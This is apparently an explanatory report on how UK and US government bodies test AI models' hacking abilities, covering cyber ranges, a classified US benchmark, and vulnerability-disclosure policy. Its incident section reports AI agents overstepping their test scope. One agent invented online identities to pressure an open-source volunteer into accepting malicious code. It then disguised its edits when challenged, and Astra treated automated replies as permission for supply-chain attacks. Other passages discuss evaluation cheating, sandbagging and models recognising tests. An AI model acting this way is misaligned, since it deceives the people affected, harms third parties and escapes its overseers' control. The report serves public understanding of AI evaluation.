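The 95% interval for 3 out of 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. To find it, suppose the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten attempts is then

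C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. If *p* were 6.7%, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. If *p* were 65.2%, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Any rate below the first figure or above the second would make AISI's result a surprise.

This wide range reflects uncertainty about how often the model succeeds, but one genuine completion is enough to show that it can. An attacker may also be able to try more than once, and the table gives the chance of at least one success.

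| True success rate | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 20% | 52% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 65% | 65% | 96% | More than 99.9% |

Even at the bottom of the interval, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the target or alert anyone, which is true of a simulation that the testers reset each time but may not be true of a real plant.

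The results are weaker evidence that the second checkpoint was better at industrial attacks than the first. If the first also had ten attempts and the two were equally capable, three completions between them would all come from the same checkpoint about 21% of the time. The second checkpoint also did better on the corporate range, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The count of successes can also include runs in which the model reached the goal without carrying out the intended attack, because a program that checks only the goal will score them as successes. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to read the transcripts to identify such runs, and AISI has since released a free tool, Transect, to help evaluators do this.

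### An undefended network and a simulated plant

AISI's first ranges had no defenders, so setting off an alert had no consequences for the model. It could scan every machine and guess passwords without trying to avoid detection.

If staff at a real plant had a one-in-five chance of noticing the model at each of the seven steps, and disconnected it when they did, it would get through all seven unnoticed about 21% of the time. A success rate of 30% without defenders would then fall to about 6%. The one-in-five figure is invented for illustration. A model that knew someone was watching might also be more careful, but AISI's score doesn't measure whether it can be.

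At a real plant, physical safeguards such as a mechanical relief valve or a hard-wired switch that shuts down an overheating machine may still work after an attacker has taken over every controller. A simulation includes such safeguards only if its builders add them, and AISI's posts on the Cooling Tower results don't mention any. Completing the range therefore shows that a model can carry out a chain of attacks on a simulated control system, but not that it could damage a power station.

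The token limit probably lowered the score, and the lack of a human expert to help when the model got stuck in the IT sections may have too. The missing defences had the opposite effect, so 30% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the model could do to a real plant.

### Zero Energy and the way into a plant

In May AISI said it was developing tougher ranges. Results from the hardest of these, Zero Energy, came out on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company doing secret commercial research, not a power plant. It is still somewhat relevant to plants, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary IT systems of Cooling Tower.

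The network has three separately managed groups of Windows computers, for corporate work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines. AISI didn't plant a route through the network. The model started without a password for the network and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research group's main administrator password, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

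OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The same kind of interval puts its true success rate on this range at 74% or more. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the range and hadn't expected any model released in 2026 to solve it.

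If these models can get through a hardened office network, the IT sections of Cooling Tower would probably be easier for them than they were for Mythos Preview in April. This is a guess, since AISI doesn't seem to have published a Cooling Tower score for either model.

Zero Energy also had a design mistake that affects this comparison. A badly configured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Plants rely on barriers between networks to keep someone in the office away from the controllers, and the models partly avoided such a barrier.

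AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The missing updates may be fairly realistic for a plant, where an update often has to wait for a maintenance shutdown.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks by themselves. He expected open-weight models with similar abilities to become available in 2027. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it once people have copies.

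The NCSC advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor. A water company can take an old pump controller off the internet today, but it may have to wait years to replace it.

### When AISI's tests reached real people

In tests like these, the models may attack something outside the test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and briefed authorities including the NCSC the same day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

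AISI made the incident public on 4 August 2026, the same day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

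The overall rate was about 8% of runs, but it differed greatly between models. The figures imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs involved such actions, or about 21%, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same problem, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also came from a single agent's long effort.

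In that effort, the agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

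AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. It had also turned off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. Some of the instructions were faulty and led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way with correct ones.

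None of the main behaviours AISI described involved industrial equipment, but the incident suggests how a test like Cooling Tower could go wrong. Some real controllers are reachable from the internet, so a model stuck on a simulated controller could look for a real one of the same type to practise on, or could mistake a real plant for part of the exercise. An old controller may carry out any correctly formatted command, whereas an open-source volunteer can refuse bad code. The safest approach is to disconnect industrial ranges from the internet entirely and supply the tools in advance, even though this makes the test less like a real attack.

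AISI chose a less drastic response. It is adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. In October it published an update on its security and a study of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. It also planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic said it would examine the transcripts itself.

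### GPT-6 Astra and simulated software projects

AISI used what it had learned to simulate a similar situation, with no connection to live systems. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install, so a utility could be compromised without anyone targeting its network.

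Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes some of the methods, which included fake accounts that argued against accurate security reviews. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

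AISI thought the main weakness of the experiment was that the model might have realised it was in a simulation. This was a reasonable worry, because in April an AI agent that AISI had put in an isolated environment worked out AISI's name, the identity of a person running it and part of the institute's recent research history. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it expects someone to check, so the 29.2% figure could be too high or too low.

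Results can also change with the task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another simulation in which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 34 serious warnings to Sol's 73. AISI designed its setting around a failure that had already happened, so the setting was good at finding that failure again. A laboratory planning an industrial test would also need to look for behaviour nobody has seen before, as AISI pointed out.

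OpenAI's normal safeguards are supposed to block these attacks, but AISI had switched them off. Government testers often have to switch off such safeguards to learn what a model can do, so they can't rely on them to keep their own tests under control.

### What AISI publishes and what it holds back

AISI doesn't seem to have published a rule for deciding which results to withhold. It works with developers under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) confirms for OpenAI, and the public doesn't know what those agreements allow. AISI's past practice is therefore the best guide to what it withholds.

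UK AISI has usually named the model and given its score, the token limit and the main weaknesses of the test. It describes attack techniques in general terms and leaves out the commands needed to repeat them. It also withholds some of its test material, and says the tasks in its 2025 trends report were a representative subset of a larger collection. Besides improving security, this helps keep scores meaningful, because developers could train a model on published tasks.

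AISI has published results that were awkward for developers. Its testers took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. That finding is better evidence of AISI's independence than its hacking scores are.

The incident report was awkward for AISI too, though keeping the incident secret would have been difficult. The agent had contacted real people and left traces on a public website run by GitHub, which had to help remove them. AISI still deserves some credit for the report's detail, including its admission that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

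Involving an intelligence agency hasn't prevented publication either. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's defences, and AISI still published the scores. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that AISI had shared the findings with the prime minister before releasing them. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks, and AISI's first report on Mythos Preview also came after Anthropic had announced the model. This timing would fit an agreement to wait until a model is public, but two cases don't prove that one exists.

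In the Zero Energy report, AISI wrote that the models' "capabilities likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". It gave the models' unexpected behaviour as its reason, so it probably meant that the tests hadn't found their limits, though the statement could also be read as a hint that AISI had kept higher scores secret.

Publication also lets outsiders notice and ask about discrepancies, even minor ones. AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gave it 2 completions in 10 on The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch, while the May post gave 3 in 10.

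The missing industrial results are harder to interpret. AISI has tested several stronger models since May, and the result of 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower left plenty of room for improvement. AISI may have stopped using Cooling Tower because the range had no defenders, or it may have tested the newer models and either judged the scores too sensitive to publish or not written them up. Some of the harder ranges it built with the NCSC may also simulate plants. AISI could clear up much of this by stating whether it still tests models on industrial ranges, even without publishing the scores.

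## The classified US benchmark and the end of public reports, 2026

AISI discloses little about its industrial tests, but it still publishes other scores. In the United States, the main government measurement of AI hacking ability has been secret since the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies 60 days to build a classified test and agree terms for examining unreleased models. Within days, officials told CAISI, the civilian centre already testing such models, to stop publishing its assessments. It is not publicly known whether the classified test includes a power grid or a water plant.

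### From Mythos to the order

In April 2026 Anthropic, a private company, held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. The company chose about 150 organisations in cyber defence to receive the model early so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

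Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a proposal for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use. One source said work on the proposal predated Mythos. By May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

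An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI, had reportedly led the opposition. Sacks welcomed the final 30-day limit because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test but not to repair much of what it finds, especially in a plant that has to wait for a maintenance shutdown.

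### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. The Commerce Department, through NIST, had only a consulting role. The Federal Register text sets out this process:

1. The three agencies develop and maintain a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model".
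3. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
4. A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
5. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
6. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

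In the third step, the NSA director's "determination" could refer to the threshold, the status of a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and objects that one official would set the standard and apply it.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the month before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of utilities on 1 October and to sell it from 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September, and the utilities would have October to look for flaws in their own systems. But the order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so the utilities might get only a day.

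Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, wrote that only part of this is voluntary, because a developer can decline the program but not the label. He is right about a model on sale, since the NSA can buy access and test it. For an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's cooperation. Koopman also objected that a developer can't see or contest the test, and the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate".

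The label itself creates no legal duty. Section 3 ends by stating that "this section" should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That restriction applies only to section 3 and doesn't affect the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls.

### The clearinghouse and the local utilities

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle. It first coordinates searches so that companies and agencies don't duplicate or disrupt one another's scanning. It then confirms that reported flaws are real, ranks them by urgency and helps distribute patches. Ranking them matters more when AI models can find flaws faster than people can fix them.

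The clearinghouse would help a water company most with its office software. If one company's scan found a flaw in a server program that hundreds of others used, the clearinghouse could confirm the flaw once and send everyone the manufacturer's patch. For an old pump controller with no patch, it could only offer advice on shielding the device.

The order also directed CISA to help infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". A small utility could receive a model that the NSA had singled out for its hacking ability. This is reasonable because the utility may have no security specialist and could use the model to find its own weak points. But somebody would still have to understand the results and test a backup copy of the control system, as Idaho National Laboratory did, to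 avoid risking an outage on the live one.

CISA may struggle to provide that help. The administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order supplied no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Service also warned that a central collection of flaws and model details would attract attackers. The government hasn't published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a utility can't tell whether it qualifies.

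### Whether the benchmark includes a plant

The phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" is broad enough to cover an attack on a substation, but it doesn't require testing for one. Section 3 mentions critical infrastructure only as something early access should help protect. It doesn't mention control systems or the Energy Department, although the three agencies can coordinate with others "as appropriate". Biden's Order 14110 was more specific and listed threats to critical infrastructure and energy security among the things to test for.

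A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave the energy secretary a part in joint testing with industry. But the Congressional Research Service describes that work as meant to improve the security of data centres and AI technology, so its purpose would be to protect AI.

The benchmark may have an industrial part, because CISA already has a model water treatment plant, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used for its test of Claude, and the NSA advises on operational technology. But 60 days is very little time to build an industrial range. AISI needed five months for Zero Energy, which simulates only an office network. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the access scheme would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI's published evaluations hadn't used a copy of a plant.

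Whether the benchmark includes industrial targets affects which models reach the threshold. A model might be only moderately good at attacking office networks but unusually good at reprogramming controllers. A general hacking test would put it below the threshold, yet a contractor with access to a control network could still use it to do serious damage. Officials could say whether the benchmark includes industrial targets without revealing any tasks, but they don't appear to have done so.

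### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models without a benchmark. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public earlier that month. The company disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly check users' nationality.

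According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted after another company told it that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' safeguards. The center called the government's grounds "vaguely specified". Anthropic acknowledged that the government had raised a potential security issue but said the issue didn't justify these steps. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to reverse its decision. In their letter, quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), they described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

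Suspending one model would achieve little if foreigners could get the same help from another. The signatories knew the models from their own work, but some had an interest in getting them back, and they may not have seen what the government had seen. CAISI could have published a comparison of Fable 5 with its rivals if officials hadn't just told it to stop issuing assessments.

The day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. On 23 June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, which is a weaker claim than breaking into them. The public accounts don't establish how many systems the testers tried or how much access they gave the model. The NSA declined to comment.

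Warner's claim, even if accurate, was about what Mythos could do for authorised testers, while the directive apparently concerned whether an outsider could get past the safeguards on the commercial versions. The government doesn't seem to have published a demonstration of the loophole, a success rate or evidence that anyone had used it. Nor could the government have relied on the order's new benchmark, which wasn't due until August.

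The White House also limited use of Mythos 5 inside the government. On 24 June, less than six weeks before the benchmark was due, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost access to the model. But AISI, a foreign government body, was testing Mythos 5 in late July, so by then the ban on foreign users had either ended or exempted AISI.

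### The framework of August

The White House finished the voluntary framework for access by 1 August. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework, so observers expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Almost everything known about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about meetings at the White House on 4 August. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day, reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but explains neither condition. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September summed up the government's message to developers as "you know what I mean". The classified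 threshold may supply the real definition.

During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part, which is compatible with the order if the NSA director decides which models are covered and other offices help examine them.

Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close as possible to the final one. AISI's experience supports this, since a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did much better than an earlier one. But testing a nearly finished model leaves the developer less time to respond to what the testers find.

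The exclusion of open-weight models is the best-supported detail. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* also reported it, citing people familiar with the meeting. The next day, Mitchell (2026) added in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include such models later. The exclusion fitted the administration's wider policy. On the day of the meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

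One practical argument for leaving out open-weight models is that Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying that the framework was never going to be "the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The NSA can also download an open-weight model after release and run its benchmark without asking anyone. But the argument about volunteering is weak for American open-weight models, whose developers might well agree to a test. A month's warning would also be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw an open model after release.

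Nobody has published a list of participants. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while Semafor reported that those companies and Meta hadn't seen the details before the August meeting. These reports could both be true if the companies had seen the draft but not the final version. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted "access to all the models" but wouldn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

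Even the invited companies had to work largely from memory, because the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the final text. Smaller developers that weren't invited hadn't seen it at all. On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for the framework, the names of the companies and the legal authority behind it (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). The White House still hadn't published the document on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)) and doesn't appear to have done so since.

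The framework is separate from the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in late September, which concerns the companies' own controls. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the signatories had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The report does not connect the auditors with the NSA's benchmark.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

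The *Wall Street Journal* reported the halt to CAISI's assessments the week after Trump signed the order. Its unnamed sources described a struggle over who would control testing, according to Hindustan Times, which carried the report. Some officials thought Cairncross, who had helped order the halt, and his allies wanted more say. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to create a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. That month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to ask about the halt.

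CAISI was in a poor position to resist. The White House forced out Collin Burns in April, and his replacement, Chris Fall, was director when NIST announced the new testing agreements in May. Fall resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. The centre's funding of $10 million a year would also give it little independence from agencies as large as the NSA.

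The Associated Press report of 8 November on the staff's informal reporting to the White House relied on two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings, while others thought a closer connection might bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting a change while the centre's assessments stay private.

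The same article said the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is slightly too broad. CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 must have come out after the June instruction, because Moonshot didn't release the model until July. Officials may have been more willing to publish a result about a Chinese model whose developer had no agreement with CAISI. They may also have recognised that AISI could publish its findings anyway.

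In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions during training or testing. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, stop it, confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume, and notify the government, according to Executive Gov. This guidance could help prevent another incident like AISI's, but it doesn't measure how dangerous any model is. CAISI's work on DualChem, the chemistry benchmark whose results Scale AI announced, also appeared in October.

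CAISI still helps to produce public guidance and tests, but it has largely stopped publishing its own assessments of named American models, which are the most useful to a utility deciding how urgently to prepare. The original instruction was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order. The main deadline for that passed on 1 August, and the assessments hadn't resumed three months later.

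### Reasons for keeping the test secret

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark has to be classified, and officials have said little about it in public. Some of the reasons therefore have to be inferred from the order's terms or taken from people who build similar tests.

The most familiar is that developers could train a model on the questions. According to Alder, Scale's Max Fenkell argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, scoring higher than their general ability justifies. A developer might also want a low score on a benchmark for dangerous abilities. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and 30 typical tasks leak. A model that could solve 40 tasks without the leak would score 58 if it had learned all the leaked answers, and the NSA would label it by mistake. A stronger model that could solve 60 would score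 only 42 if its developer had trained it to fail the leaked tasks, and it would avoid the label.

This is a good reason to hide the tasks, but hiding them doesn't require classification. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private, and AISI withholds some of its tasks. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in July NIST launched a platform that grades models on data it doesn't release. Classification adds criminal penalties for leaks, and a classified computer would stop the developer from reading the prompts as they arrived, but both benefits would remain if the score were published after the test.

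Protecting attack methods is a stronger reason for classification in particular. The NSA may want to know whether a model can reproduce a technique that the agency uses or has seen a foreign government use. It may also test models on flaws that manufacturers haven't fixed. Publishing those tasks, or transcripts of a model solving them, could give attackers working methods. That risk doesn't justify withholding an overall success rate, and AISI published its Zero Energy scores even though the NCSC had helped with the range.

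A secret threshold might also prevent developers from aiming just below it. In the example above, a company that knew the threshold was 50 could stop improving its model's hacking at 49, or teach the model to hide its ability. Stopping at 49 would be welcome, since the model really would be less dangerous. Hiding ability is a serious problem, but testers can look for signs of deliberate failure and repeat the test after release. Secrecy also has a drawback, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily plan for the 30-day review. The order allows the agencies to tell developers the threshold, which helps them plan but also makes it possible for them to aim just below it.

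The order's confidentiality and intellectual property terms also protect unreleased models, but ordinary contracts can do the same. A score alone needs little protection once the model is on sale.

Cairncross has made a different argument, that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished it, and he wanted a structure that could change quickly. This supports a framework that officials can revise, but they could still publish each revision. NIST does this with its guidance, and the October practices draw on the third revision of its document on responding to cyber incidents. A short public version of the August framework could define the models it covers and explain how to take part, while leaving the benchmark's tasks classified.

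## Agencies that both attack and defend as judges of AI

The NSA, which sets the classified threshold for American AI models, also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. GCHQ does the same for Britain, and its NCSC helps AISI with its tests. Both agencies know from experience which hacking skills are dangerous. They also use those skills, so they may want to keep secret a flaw that a model finds during a test, or to use the model themselves.

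### Two missions in one agency

In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee before his confirmation as NSA director, General Joshua Rudd described the agency's "two core missions" as signals intelligence and cybersecurity (*Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*). Signals intelligence includes intercepting foreign communications and getting into foreign networks. The cybersecurity mission protects the government's national security systems and the companies that supply the armed forces. Rudd also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations.

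The missions to attack and defend conflict when both sides use the same product. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a pump controller that American and Chinese waterworks both use. If it tells the manufacturer, the American plants can fix the flaw, but so can the Chinese ones, and the NSA loses a way into the Chinese plants.

In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive branch a separate agency within the Defense Department and giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate heads. Obama kept the joint leadership. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and intelligence branches, arguing that attackers and defenders need to learn from each other. It created a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, but kept it inside the agency. The AI Security Center, which the 2024 memorandum put in charge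 of the NSA's classified tests, is part of that directorate.

Britain also chose to keep attack and defence together. The NCSC opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, combining GCHQ's information security branch with several other government bodies. It has its own chief executive and deals openly with businesses and the public.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

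In May the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to spread around the world. It disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and stopped production at several Renault factories. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, using EternalBlue and other tools.

Many victims could have avoided the damage by installing the patch, but they'd had only two months to do so, while the NSA had known about the flaw for years. The case also shows that secret flaws can be stolen as well as rediscovered. At a 6% yearly rediscovery rate, a flaw has an even chance of staying secret for about 11 years. Adding a 3% yearly chance of theft (an invented figure) cuts that to about seven and a half years.

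### How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

The US procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The government set it up in 2010 but didn't reveal its existence until 2014. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps in the original charter:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the manufacturer reports it to a secretariat and recommends either disclosing or keeping it.
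2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. They have five days to say how each choice would affect their work.
4. If they can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command, the Department of Homeland Security and the Energy Department.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to act. Otherwise the board reconsiders the flaw every year, or sooner if criminals or foreign governments start using it.

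The board can also disclose the flaw only to selected organisations, or limit how agencies use it. If a controller had no patch, for example, the board could have officials privately tell utilities how to protect the device.

For the first three years, agencies didn't follow the charter. Michael Daniel, who advised Obama on cybersecurity, told the publication Zetter Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that it did so internally. So the agency with perhaps the most to gain from keeping its flaws secret was deciding for itself whether to disclose them.

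In November 2017, the first Trump administration published a revised charter for using and disclosing security flaws, after the Shadow Brokers leak had added to demands for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The charter gives priority to the public's interest and to infrastructure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw.

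GCHQ (2018) published the British process a year later and acknowledged that it doesn't disclose every flaw it finds. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw before GCHQ's Equity Board does. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC and answers to its chief executive, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reported that the chief executive also had the final review. The reviewers weigh how useful the flaw is for intelligence, whether anyone can fix it and how much harm it could do if someone else found it. They revisit every decision within 12 months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

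| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of several departments and agencies | GCHQ and the NCSC, with other departments "as required" |
| Reason needed to keep a flaw | A "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it | A "clear and overriding" national security benefit |
| Some of the exceptions | Flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements or received from foreign governments under agreements | Flaws that allies have shared; products the manufacturer no longer supports |
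| Who oversees it | Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Published counts | One year, 2023 | Apparently none |

The exceptions could leave out much industrial equipment. The 2017 US charter doesn't count a lack of security features as a vulnerability if the device was designed that way, as many controllers were. The British process excludes unsupported products on the grounds that nobody would issue a patch. Officials in both countries could therefore know how to take over an old controller without having to ask a board whether to warn its owners. SecurityWeek also pointed out that each country exempts flaws the other has shared, so a flaw the NSA passes to GCHQ won't get a second review in Britain.

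Tech Monitor's account of the British launch quoted an official who said the commissioner's oversight provided "world class assurance". According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, that oversight began at GCHQ's request and has had a basis in law since 8 December 2022. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* welcomed the publication but objected that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence agencies. The commissioner can check whether the decision-makers follow their criteria, but this oversight doesn't give utilities or manufacturers a vote.

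The only American figures are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden released. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new to the process and 10 had been through it in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't know how many of these flaws manufacturers have patched, because they don't collect that information.

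Officials used to say that the process disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. The 2023 count can't confirm this because it leaves out the flaws the government kept. If the 29 disclosed flaws were 90% of the new cases, the government kept about three, but if they were half, it kept 29. Neither number would include flaws exempted from the process.

### Flaws that an AI model finds

Both processes predate AI models that can find flaws on their own, so how they apply depends mostly on who runs the test.

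Suppose the NSA runs a classified test on a copy of Northfield Electric's substation, and the AI model finds an unknown programming error in the relays. The US process covers flaws that the government or its contractors discover. On an ordinary reading, the model's find counts as the NSA's discovery, so the NSA should submit it for review. If the model had found only that the relays obey anyone who sends a correctly formatted command, the exclusion for insecure designs would probably apply.

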